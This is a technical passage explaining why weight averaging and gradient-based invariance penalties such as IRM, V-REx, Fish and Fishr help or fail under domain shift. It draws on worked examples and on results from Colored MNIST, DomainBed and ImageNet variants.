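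The first three terms give the error of an ensemble, which Ueda and Nakano derived in 1996. Ramé and colleagues added the last term to account for the difference between averaging predictions and averaging weights. $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance in weight space between the average and the member farthest from it. This last term is small when the members are close together, because the effects of their deviations from the mean largely cancel.

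If the members' weights are far apart, the distance term can outweigh the other terms. In the two-unit network described earlier, bias, variance and covariance are all zero, so all of the averaged network's error comes from the distance between the weights.

### Two worked cases

Two invented cases show how differently averaging can perform. In both, the members are close enough that the distance term is negligible. In case A, squared bias is 0.04, variance is 0.10 and covariance is 0.03. In case B, squared bias is 0.40, variance is 0.02 and covariance is 0.015.

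A single network in case A has an expected error of $0.04+0.10=0.14$. With 20 members, the expected error is $0.04+0.10/20+0.03\times19/20=0.0735$. In case B, the expected error is $0.40+0.02=0.42$ for a single network and $0.40+0.02/20+0.015\times19/20\approx0.415$ with 20 members.

| Members | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.416 |
| 20 | 0.0735 | 0.415 |
| No limit | 0.070 | 0.415 |

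Averaging nearly halves the error in case A and removes about 1% of it in case B. The reduction is $(\mathrm{var}-\mathrm{cov})(M-1)/M$, whatever the bias. Covariance cannot exceed variance, so, ignoring the distance term, averaging cannot raise the expected squared error above that of a typical member. It can still lower accuracy.

Adding members soon stops reducing the error much. In case A, the error cannot fall below 0.07 however many networks are added, but halving the covariance would bring it to 0.059 with the same 20 members. DiWA uses separate training runs to lower this covariance. To test the reasoning, Ramé and colleagues measured diversity as the ratio of errors that differ between two networks to errors they share. On the "Art" domain of Office-Home, networks from separate runs were more diverse than checkpoints from one run. The average's advantage over its members grew with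 their diversity, and it grew faster when the average had more members, as the factor $(M-1)/M$ implies.

### How each shift affects bias and variance

Ramé and colleagues connect correlation shift to bias under two assumptions. The mean prediction $\bar f$ must be nearly correct on all source inputs, and the difference between the source and target labels of an input must have a limit. Let $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the correct labels of $x$ in the two domains, and $\mathcal{X}_S$ and $\mathcal{X}_T$ the sets of inputs that can occur in them. The mean squared bias on the target domain is then

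$$\int_{\mathcal{X}_T\cap\mathcal{X}_S}(f_T(x)-f_S(x))^2p_T(x)\,dx+\int_{\mathcal{X}_T\setminus\mathcal{X}_S}(f_T(x)-\bar f(x))^2p_T(x)\,dx$$

plus a small remainder. The first integral is correlation shift. It covers inputs that occur in both domains with different labels. Every well-trained network has learned the source label for these inputs, so all the members are wrong together.

It is reasonable to assume that source bias is small for a large network with representative training data and sensible hyperparameters. This assumption suits DiWA, which keeps the best checkpoint of each run, but it suits the moving average less well because the earliest checkpoints come from before the network has fitted the training data.

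The second integral, called support mismatch, covers inputs that never occur in the source domain. Diversity shift can therefore raise the bias too. If every network trained on photographs misclassified pencil sketches in the same way, averaging the networks would not correct the error. Ramé and colleagues suggest that pretraining can reduce the support mismatch term, since it may give the network features in which the two domains overlap.

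Their result for variance needs stronger assumptions. It holds the training data, the target data and the initial weights fixed, and assumes that the network is in the kernel regime. This is an idealisation of very wide networks, in which the trained network behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for unknown functions. A function $K(x,x')$, which depends only on the initial weights, measures how similar the network takes two inputs to be. The result also assumes that $K(x,x)$ has the same value $\lambda_S$ for every training input and that different training inputs have almost no similarity. The variance at a target input $x$ is then approximately

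$$\mathrm{var}(x)\approx K(x,x)-\frac{1}{\lambda_S}\sum_{x_S}K(x,x_S)^2$$

where the sum runs over the training inputs. Each training example that resembles $x$ lowers the variance, because it constrains what the networks can predict there. Averaged over the target data, the variance becomes

$$\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\mathrm{MMD}^2+\lambda_T-\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\beta_T$$

Here $n_S$ is the number of training examples, and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between the source and target inputs. The other two, $\lambda_T$ and $\beta_T$, depend only on similarities within the target data. The expression contains no labels, so the variance grows when the target inputs differ from the source inputs, whether or not their labels change.

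The result relies on the strong assumption that training inputs hardly resemble one another. Researchers have instead found blocks of similar examples in trained networks, and Ramé and colleagues only sketch a proof for this case. The result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a fine-tuned ResNet-50.

Case A then corresponds to a diversity shift with small support mismatch, and case B to a correlation shift. Averaging can reduce the error in case A because the networks make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, but not in case B, where they make the same predictions and those predictions are no longer correct.

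### The test on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is simple enough to calculate the correlation-shift term directly. Take the domains with 90% and 80% colour agreement as sources and the reversed domain as the target. In the pooled source data, a red high digit has label 1 with probability 0.94, and a red low digit with probability 0.65. On the target domain, these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.04. Green digits mirror them. Colour and shape point to the same label in 30% of target images and to different labels in the other 70%, so the mean squared difference is $0.3\times0.69^2+0.7\times0.62^2\approx0.41$. (The proposition assumes labels without noise, so this calculation uses the average label for each kind of image.)

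The term is about as large as the bias in case B. Adding more networks to the average does not help, because both source probabilities for red digits are above one half. A network that fits the pooled data perfectly therefore predicts 1 for every red image, whatever its shape. It scores 10% on the target domain, and so does any average of such networks.

Ramé and colleagues tested averaging on this dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the reversed domain:

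| Method | Training-domain selection | Test-domain selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| Moving average, one run | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| DiWA, greedy, up to 20 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| DiWA, uniform, 20 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| DiWA, uniform, 60 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The ensemble's score matters most here because an ensemble combines predictions, so incompatible weights cannot explain its failure. Its members must share errors, as the bias explanation requires.

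With test-domain selection, ERM does better than uniform averaging because the experimenter can pick the one network among 20 that relies least on colour, while the uniform average also includes the other 19. Greedy DiWA matches ERM because it adds very few networks to the best one. Fishr reached 58.9% in published results with test-domain selection, but like IRM, it scored only about 10% with training-domain selection.

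Averaging slightly hurt performance when the 90% domain was the target. Under training-domain selection, ERM scored 71.5%, the ensemble 71.0% and the uniform weight average of 20 networks 69.1%. Shared reliance on colour probably did not cause the drop, because colour carries little information in the pooled source data for this target. The gap between the ensemble and the weight average suggests that the networks' weights were not fully compatible.

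### The rival explanation by flatness

Cha and colleagues, who proposed SWAD, explained the success of averaging by flatness, which means that the loss rises little when the weights change slightly. Checkpoints from a training run tend to lie around the edge of a low-loss region, and their average tends to lie nearer the middle. Their theoretical argument is an upper bound on target error:

$$\mathcal{E}_T(\theta)\le\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Div}(p_S,p_T)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal{E}}_S(\theta+\delta)+C$$

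$\mathrm{Div}$ measures the difference between the source and target inputs. The middle term is the highest training loss within distance $\gamma$ of the weights, so it is lower at a flat minimum. $C$ depends on the size of the training set and the complexity of the network.

Ramé and colleagues raise three objections. First, the bound adds the shift and the flatness as separate terms, so a flatter minimum lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent. The bound therefore does not explain why averaging would be especially useful out of distribution.

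They also compare averaging with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which directly seeks flat minima by minimising the highest loss near the current weights. On Office-Home, SAM found minima about as flat as those of the moving average, but its accuracy on the "Art" domain was lower. SAM also trailed averaging in Cha and colleagues' results on DomainBed's five real-image datasets, where its mean accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 66.9% for SWAD and 63.3% for ERM.

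The third objection is that combining SAM with the moving average made the minimum flatter than either method alone but did not improve accuracy on "Art". On DomainBed, SWAD with SAM averaged 65.5%, 1.4 points less than SWAD with ordinary training. SAM also lowered the accuracy of a uniform average of 20 DiWA networks on "Art" from 67.3% to 66.7%, although it slightly raised the accuracy of single networks. Ramé and colleagues found that checkpoints from a SAM run were less diverse than checkpoints from an ERM run, so averaging would have less variance to remove.

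The experiments are good evidence that flatness is not the main reason averaging works. Flatness may still make a smaller contribution, since SAM beat ERM on average. The objection to the bound is weaker, because an upper bound can be loose and may not reflect how shift and flatness interact in the actual error.

Flatness may also explain why the weight average was slightly but consistently more accurate than an ensemble of the same members on Office-Home and PACS. The ensemble comparison leaves out this difference, which belongs to the distance term that the formula does not spell out. As a first explanation, Ramé and colleagues cite the model soups paper's analysis, which involves the curvature of the loss on the target data and the network's confidence.

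### Members that rely on different spurious features

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on five shifted variants of ImageNet, the WiSE-FT averaged model correctly classified a substantial share of images that both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model got wrong. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, this share was larger than the averaged model's accuracy gain over the better of the two, so it must also have misclassified some images that the better model got right.

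They explain the effect with an invented example. A classifier has to distinguish dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. Two models use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first model scores dog, cow and camel 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it predicts "cow". The second scores them 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so it predicts "camel". The averaged scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined prediction is "dog". Averaging helps here because shape raises the score for the right class in both models, while the two spurious features raise the scores for different wrong classes.

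Lin and colleagues then analyse a model with three classes and many features. Invariant features always indicate the right class. Each spurious feature indicates the right class in training, but on the target domain it takes a random class with probability $p$. Suppose two networks have each learned two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common. Ignoring ties, a single network gives a particular wrong answer only if all three of its spurious features indicate that class, which has a probability of $(p/3)^3$, or 2.7% when $p=0.9$. The combined model has four invariant features, so at least five of its six spurious features must indicate that class, which has a probability of about 1.1%.

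More generally, let both networks learn $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ spurious features, again without overlap. Each network's target accuracy is an increasing function of

$$t=(1-p)\sqrt{n_s}+\frac{n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

and the combined model's accuracy is the same function of $\sqrt{2}\,t$. The combined model has twice as much evidence for the right class, but the random votes of its spurious features partly cancel, so their spread grows only by $\sqrt2$. This is the same arithmetic as in the decomposition, where averaging two networks with zero covariance halves the variance and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt2$. On this point the two explanations agree, and Lin and colleagues add a reason why covariance might be low.

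Lin and colleagues also analyze combinations of models of unequal quality. Ramé and colleagues assume that all the models come from the same distribution of training procedures, which does not describe a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a network that has learned five invariant features does worse when combined with one that has learned none.

The explanations seem to conflict over correlation shift. Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a ten-class dataset in which each image has 32 colour patches. In training, the colour of every patch corresponds to the digit. In testing, this link fails with probability $p$ for each patch. They trained two networks from different random weights and combined their predictions:

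| Probability that a link fails | First network | Second network | Combined predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

Combining the models' predictions helps at every level, although it helps less when most of the links between spurious features and the label no longer hold. All the spurious features in this dataset change their relation to the label, so combining models can help even under correlation shift.

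Colored MNIST contains every combination of colour and shape in training, so the data determine the best prediction for each one, and well-trained networks converge on it. In MultiColorMNIST, by contrast, the patches always agree during training, so the data do not determine which patches a network should rely on when they conflict. Different networks rely on different patches, which produces variance that averaging can reduce. If one treats the 32 colours as a single feature, most test images count as diversity shift under Ye and colleagues' definition, because their combination of colours never occurs in training.

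In a further test that supports this reading, Lin and colleagues reduced the dataset to one spurious feature. Both networks learned it, and combining them brought little gain. Whether the networks share their mistakes therefore matters more than how the shift is classified. However, the MultiColorMNIST gains came from averaging predictions, and two networks trained from different random weights would usually be too far apart for weight averaging to work.

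Lin and colleagues also offer an explanation for the small advantage of weight averaging over ensembling. Their model has one layer that selects features and another that classifies them, and weight averaging averages the members' weights in both layers. A feature that both members have learned then counts four times as much as a feature that only one has learned, compared with twice as much in an ensemble. Weight averaging should therefore do better than ensembling when the shared features are mainly invariant, and worse when they are mainly spurious. This explanation is compatible with the one based on curvature, and neither study distinguishes between them experimentally.

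### Overconfident members

Spurious features can cancel only if the averaged models have similar influence. Lin and colleagues found that this condition fails in WiSE-FT. The pretrained CLIP model's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but the fine-tuned model was far too confident on shifted data. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy was 37% but its average confidence was above 70%. Its mistakes therefore had too much influence on the average.

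The usual correction for overconfidence divides a model's output scores by a constant, but WiSE-FT combines weights and never sees the separate outputs. Lin and colleagues instead changed the fine-tuning. Their method, balanced averaging (BANG), uses label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a lower value such as 0.8 and spreads the rest over the other classes. It can also use Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The experimenter then averages the resulting model with the pretrained one as before. The results for CLIP ViT-B/16 are accuracies in per cent:

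| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuned with both changes | 82.9 | 72.7 | 65.8 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 52.2 | 56.6 |
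| BANG with both changes | 81.6 | 73.1 | 79.7 | 58.2 | 54.8 | 58.9 | 64.9 |

BANG gains 1.9 points on average over WiSE-FT, with almost no change on ImageNet. Most of the gain comes from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rises by six points. The new fine-tuning also improves the fine-tuned model on its own, so the gain might have little to do with confidence. To check this, Lin and colleagues divided the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging. This nearly matched BANG, which suggests that balancing the confidence of the averaged models accounts for much of the improvement.

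### Members trained on separate domains

DiWA trains every member on all the source domains together. Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling patient data to do this. In *The Mean is the Mirage*, Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when each hospital fine-tunes the same pretrained network on its own data and someone later averages the weights for use at a new hospital. They followed DiWA's recipe but trained each member on a single domain. They tested two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, on five medical and four ordinary image datasets.

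They argue that such members are too different to average. Using ViT-B/32 models trained on the photos, cartoons and sketches of PACS, they treated each layer's weights as a vector and measured the angles between models. The angles were small in the early layers and grew with depth, and were largest in the final classifier, which had started from random weights. There they exceeded 80° for some pairs. The average of two vectors of equal length at an angle $\vartheta$ is $\cos(\vartheta/2)$ times as long as either one, so at 80° it is about 23% shorter.

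Shrinkage alone does not explain errors, because multiplying all the class scores by the same factor does not change which is highest. Large angles between networks' weights are not necessarily harmful either. In Lin and colleagues' model, two networks that share no features have weights at right angles, yet averaging their weights gives the same predictions as ensembling them. Angles can show that networks have diverged, but finding out whether their average still works requires measuring its accuracy.

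On the medical datasets, the tests do show a loss from averaging weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ViT-B/32:

| Method | Atypical cell division | Organs in CT scans | Tumour tissue | Melanoma | Diabetic eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 89.2 | 69.9 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 49.8 |
| Uniform weight average | 89.7 | 66.9 | 89.5 | 85.6 | 49.5 |
| Entropy-adaptive average | 89.7 | 70.2 | 93.9 | 87.1 | 52.3 |

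The uniform weight average is less accurate than the ensemble on four of the five datasets, by up to 2.9 points. With ViT-B/16, it is less accurate on all five. Both methods use the same members, so the gaps come from combining weights instead of predictions, the effect described by the distance term in the decomposition. The gaps are small compared with the failure on Colored MNIST. The accuracy tables do not include the individual networks, so they don't show whether the average did worse than its members.

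The results on ordinary image datasets complicate the explanation based on angles. The uniform weight average beat the ensemble in five of eight comparisons on these datasets. Its largest advantage, 83.9% against 80.5%, was on PACS with ViT-B/32, the dataset and network on which Ambekar and colleagues measured the angles.

The entropy-adaptive method changes each network's share of the average for every incoming batch of unlabelled target images. Entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, is low when a network puts most of its probability $p_c$ on one class. Each network's share of the averaged encoder (all the layers before the classifier) is proportional to the inverse of its mean entropy on the batch. The method sets the shares for the final classifiers separately, to avoid blending classifiers that conflict. In a test with PACS batches made up mostly of one class, accuracy was 85.2% with adaptive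 shares but no separate treatment of the classifiers, and 87.3% with it.

The method had the best accuracy on all nine datasets with both networks, but it uses target images, which DiWA does not, and this may explain part of its advantage. It also depends on confidence being a good sign of accuracy. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP model was highly confident on images it mostly got wrong, and a network like that would get a large weight in the average. Ambekar and colleagues acknowledge that relying on entropy under severe shifts is a limitation, and suggest adding other signals, such as whether predictions stay the same when the image changes slightly.

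## How gradient-based invariance penalties work

Averaging networks cannot correct a mistake that all of them make, such as relying on colour in Colored MNIST. Invariance penalties are meant to prevent such mistakes during training by penalising the use of features whose relation to the label varies between the source domains.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The underlying idea is that a predictor resting on a stable mechanism should be optimal in every training domain at once. Arjovsky and colleagues explain it with three variables:

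$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1)$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$.

For a linear predictor that uses only $X_1$, the best coefficient is 1 in both domains. If the predictor uses both variables, the best coefficient on $X_2$ is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. ERM therefore relies mostly on $X_2$, which follows $Y$ closely in the training data. If $X_2$ were a million in some target domain regardless of $Y$, ERM's predictions would be useless, while predictions from $X_1$ would not change. The small difference between 0.91 and 0.95 is a clue in the training data that $X_2$ is unreliable.

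Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this clue. It splits a network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns inputs into features, and a classifier $w$ on top. Let $R_e$ be the risk in domain $e$, meaning the average loss there. IRM looks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in all the training domains:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

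Each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, which makes the problem too hard to solve directly. Arjovsky and colleagues considered measuring how far $w$ lies from the best classifier in each domain, but this distance behaves badly. As the representation shrinks the contribution of $X_2$ towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight on it, so the distance jumps at exactly the solution they wanted. Their practical version, IRMv1, uses a gradient instead:

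$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole network, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. If a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would lower the loss in domain $e$, the gradient is nonzero, so the network is not optimal there and the penalty is positive. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

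The three-variable example is simple enough to work out. For the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ with squared error, the gradient is

$$2\left[\sigma^2(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2\right]$$

For this to be zero at two different values of $\sigma^2$, both $b^2$ and the expression in round brackets must be zero. So $b=0$, and $a$ is either 1, which gives the predictor based on the cause, or 0, which predicts zero for every input. The ordinary loss term rules out $a=0$, because the squared error there is twice as large as at $a=1$.

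The IRMv1 penalty measures only whether rescaling the predictor's output would lower the loss in each training domain. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can pass such a linear test without being invariant, and that the objective is not convex, so the result depends on the starting weights. Their proof that invariance carries over from the training domains to unseen ones covers only linear relationships. It also assumes that the training domains differ enough, and the number of domains required grows with the number of input variables.

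### Penalising differences in risk

V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, compares the risks directly. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the $m$ training risks to the loss:

$$\sum_{e}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

With two domains, this amounts to penalising $(R_A-R_B)^2$. The reasoning is that future shifts will go in the same direction as the differences between training domains, but may be larger. Colored MNIST shows why equal risks would then help. A colour-only model has errors of 10% and 20% in the two training domains. If colour agreement falls by the same amount again, to 70%, the model's error rises to 30%, while a shape-only model's error stays at 25%.

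Krueger and colleagues also propose a stricter version that minimises the worst risk over such extrapolated domains. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) notes that they found the variance penalty smoother to optimise.

The penalty often has to be strong. Using error rates instead of the usual loss, the colour model has an average training error of 0.15 and a squared difference in risk of 0.01, while the shape model has 0.25 and 0. The colour model has the lower sum of average error and penalty unless the coefficient on the squared difference exceeds 10. V-REx can therefore improve accuracy on the target domain only by raising training error, which in this example rises most in the domain where colour worked best.

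V-REx and IRM can treat the same predictor differently when one domain is noisier than another. In the three-variable example, the stable predictor $X_1$ has a squared error of 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second, because $Y$ is noisier there. V-REx would penalise this predictor, but IRM would not. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their V-REx penalty cannot distinguish a domain that the model has fitted badly from one with noisy labels, and could make the model equally bad in every domain. They expect V-REx to do better when the distribution of inputs also changes, since equalising the risks pushes the model to fit rare inputs as well as common ones. In *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020), Xie, Ye and colleagues argued that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification and proposed a slightly different penalty to supply one.

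### Comparing the mean gradients of the domains

Two domains can have equal risks even when training on each would change the weights differently. Several methods therefore compare the gradients of the loss across domains. A gradient has one entry for each weight in the network, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let $g_e$ be the mean gradient over the examples of domain $e$.

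Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA) penalises the squared distance between the mean gradients. For two domains, it is

$$\|g_A-g_B\|_2^2$$

and for more domains it is the variance of the mean gradients between domains, added up over all the weights. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, arrive at this method by asking how a network would adapt to each domain. They represent the adapted network by one small gradient step, from $\theta$ to $\theta-\alpha g_e$. If the mean gradients are equal, every domain produces the same adapted network, so a separate predictor for each domain would bring no gain to first order.

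They also give a condition, called controllability, under which an invariant predictor is the right goal. Every domain the model might encounter must have a modified version in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the modified version could be a studio photograph of the same dog under the same light in front of a green screen. If studio pictures are among the possible target domains, a model that ignores the background has the best worst-case performance. If the model will only ever encounter animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps, and ignoring it reduces accuracy. Training data from a few domains cannot show which case applies to the target.

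Fish, by Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, uses the inner product of the mean gradients instead of their distance. For two domains the loss is

$$\tfrac12(R_A+R_B)-\gamma\,g_A\cdot g_B$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reward for alignment. The inner product is large and positive when a step that lowers the loss in one domain also lowers it in the other. Minimising this loss directly would require second derivatives, because the gradient of an inner product of gradients is

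$$\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B)=H_Ag_B+H_Bg_A$$

$H_e$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in domain $e$. For a network with millions of weights, these products require a lot of computation at every step.

Fish avoids them by taking ordinary gradient steps on a copy of the network, one domain after another, and then moving the original weights part of the way towards the copy. Suppose the copy takes a step of size $\alpha$ on domain A and then one on domain B. The first step has already changed the weights, so the second gradient is approximately $g_B-\alpha H_Bg_A$. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total movement is

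$$-\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B)$$

The first term lowers the loss and the second raises the inner product, so the copy's movement does both without requiring explicit second derivatives.

The expansion is an approximation for small steps. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) measured the angles between Fish's updates and the gradients of individual domains on Colored MNIST and PACS. The angles fluctuated considerably, and the domain gradients were less correlated than under ERM. Fish may therefore fail to align gradients in practice, even though the expansion suggests it should.

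AND-mask, by Parascandolo and colleagues, changes the update instead of adding a penalty. With two domains, it updates weight $j$ by

$$\Delta\theta_j=\begin{cases}-\eta\,\dfrac{g_{A,j}+g_{B,j}}{2} & \text{if } g_{A,j}\text{ and }g_{B,j}\text{ have the same sign}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With more domains, the rule needs a threshold for agreement. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes it as setting a domain's gradient component to zero when most other domains do not share its sign.

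The three methods can treat the same gradients differently. Suppose the mean gradients of two weights are $(4,1)$ in domain A and $(1,-1)$ in domain B. IGA's penalty is $3^2+2^2=13$, and most of it comes from the first weight, even though a gradient step on either domain would lower that weight. Fish's inner product is $4-1=3$, which is positive, so Fish treats the domains as aligned even though their gradients for the second weight have opposite signs. AND-mask updates the first weight and leaves the second unchanged.

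The inner product can grow just because the gradients get longer, even if their directions are no better aligned. AND-mask ignores size, so it counts a large gradient and a tiny one as agreeing if their signs match. Ramé and colleagues add in the Fishr paper that AND-mask can create dead zones, where the signs conflict and the weights stop moving. All three methods average the gradients over each domain's examples before comparing domains, so they discard information about how much individual gradients disagree within a domain.

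### Fishr compares gradient variances

Fishr keeps this information. Let $g_e^i$ be the gradient for example $i$ of domain $e$, which has $n_e$ examples. The gradient variance of the domain is a vector with one entry per weight,

$$v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}(g_e^i-g_e)^2$$

where the square applies to each entry separately. With $|\mathcal{E}|$ training domains and $v$ as the average of their variance vectors, the penalty is

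$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Fishr}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_e\|v_e-v\|_2^2$$

The total training loss is the average risk over the domains plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{Fishr}}$.

A calculation for a single weight shows how this differs from comparing means. Take four examples from each domain, with these gradients:

| | Gradients | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 0.1, −0.1, 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.0667 |
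| Domain B | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.0133 |

Both means are zero, so IGA's penalty and Fish's inner product are also zero. The average variance is 0.04, and each domain's variance differs from it by 0.0267, so Fishr's penalty is $0.0267^2\approx0.00071$. With $\lambda=1000$, the default for Fishr's DomainBed runs, this adds 0.71 to the loss.

If the weight is the bias of a two-class classifier (the constant added to its score), each gradient under the usual classification loss is the predicted probability minus the label. So the predictions in domain A are off by 0.1 on two examples and by 0.3 on the other two, while all those in domain B are off by 0.1. The mean squared error is 0.05 in domain A and 0.01 in domain B. For the bias, Fishr therefore does much the same as V-REx with squared error as the risk, except that Fishr subtracts the mean gradient before squaring.

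For the classifier's other weights, the gradient also includes the feature that the weight multiplies. Fishr compares squared errors weighted by the squares of these features, which Ramé and colleagues call a feature-adaptive version of V-REx. For example, a feature might be 1 for half the examples in each domain and 0 for the rest. In domain A, predictions are off by 0.3 in either direction when the feature is 1 and by 0.1 when it is 0. In domain B, these errors are swapped. Both domains have a mean squared error of 0.05, so the V-REx penalty with squared error would be zero. But the gradients for this feature's weight are 0.3, −0.3, 0 and 0 in domain A, and 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0 in domain B. Their variances are 0.06 and 0.0067, and Fishr's penalty is again about 0.00071. Fishr can therefore detect that the model fails on different groups of examples in the two domains, even when the mean squared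 errors match.

### Why matched variances should help

The theoretical case for Fishr starts from Parascandolo and colleagues' idea that a good solution should be hard to vary. A network might combine one strategy that works in domain A with another that works in domain B. Changing some of its weights could then leave the loss in A almost the same while greatly raising it in B. The inconsistency score measures this at the trained weights $\theta^*$:

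$$\mathcal{I}^\epsilon(\theta^*)=\max_{(A,B)}\ \max_{\theta\in N^\epsilon_{A,\theta^*}}\big|R_B(\theta)-R_A(\theta^*)\big|$$

The set $N^\epsilon_{A,\theta^*}$ contains all weights reachable from $\theta^*$ without the risk in A ever changing by more than $\epsilon$. The score is high if some of these weights give a very different risk in B.

To simplify the score, Ramé and colleagues assume that $\theta^*$ is a minimum in every domain at once and that the risk around it is a quadratic bowl. They also treat the Hessians as diagonal, so that each weight $i$ has its own curvature $\lambda_i^e$ in domain $e$. For small $\epsilon$, the score becomes

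$$\mathcal{I}^\epsilon(\theta^*)=\max_{(A,B)}\left(R_B(\theta^*)-R_A(\theta^*)+\epsilon\max_i\frac{\lambda_i^B}{\lambda_i^A}\right)$$

The first part is the difference in risk that V-REx penalises. The second depends on the curvature. If the curvature along a weight is 0.5 in domain A and 5 in domain B, a change to that weight that raises the risk in A by 0.01 raises it in B by 0.1. The score takes the maximum over both orders of every pair of domains, so it is lowest when all domains have the same risk and curvatures.

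Computing Hessians during training would be too expensive, so Fishr uses gradient variances as a substitute. The link takes four steps:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. For each input, this averages the products of gradient entries over labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities.
2. Replace those labels with the real ones. This gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which needs only the gradients that training computes anyway.
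3. Subtract the mean gradient, which turns the empirical Fisher matrix into the gradient covariance, up to a constant factor. At a minimum the mean gradient is zero, so this changes nothing.
4. Keep only the diagonal, which is the gradient variance.

Ramé and colleagues admit that theory does not fully justify the second step and say they trade guarantees for efficiency. For example, if a two-class classifier predicts label 1 with probability $p$, the curvature and the Fisher information for its bias are both $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 for $p=0.9$. If 90% of the examples with this prediction have label 1, the mean squared gradient is also 0.09. If only 60% do, it is $0.6\times0.1^2+0.4\times0.9^2=0.33$, almost four times the curvature. Gradient variance is therefore a good substitute for curvature when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies, but can be a poor one when the network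 is overconfident.

On Colored MNIST, the substitution worked well. For a trained ERM network, the cosine similarity between the gradient variances and the Hessian diagonals was at least 0.996 in both training domains, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Training with Fishr also matched the quantities that the theory says it should. The table gives squared distances between the two training domains:

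| Quantity | ERM | Fishr |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient variances | 1.6 | 0.000041 |
| Risks | 0.010 | 0.0000038 |
| Hessian diagonals | 0.29 | 0.00027 |

Fishr is designed to equalise curvature across domains, while SWAD and SAM are designed to find flat minima. Fishr's Hessians matched across domains, but it ended at a fairly sharp minimum. ERM found a flatter one and failed on the target domain.

Ramé and colleagues offer a second argument, which does not depend on training having finished. In very wide networks, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are closely tied to how fast the network learns different patterns. If these eigenvalues are similar across domains, the network should learn from all domains at similar speeds and be less likely to fit one of them early with a shortcut.

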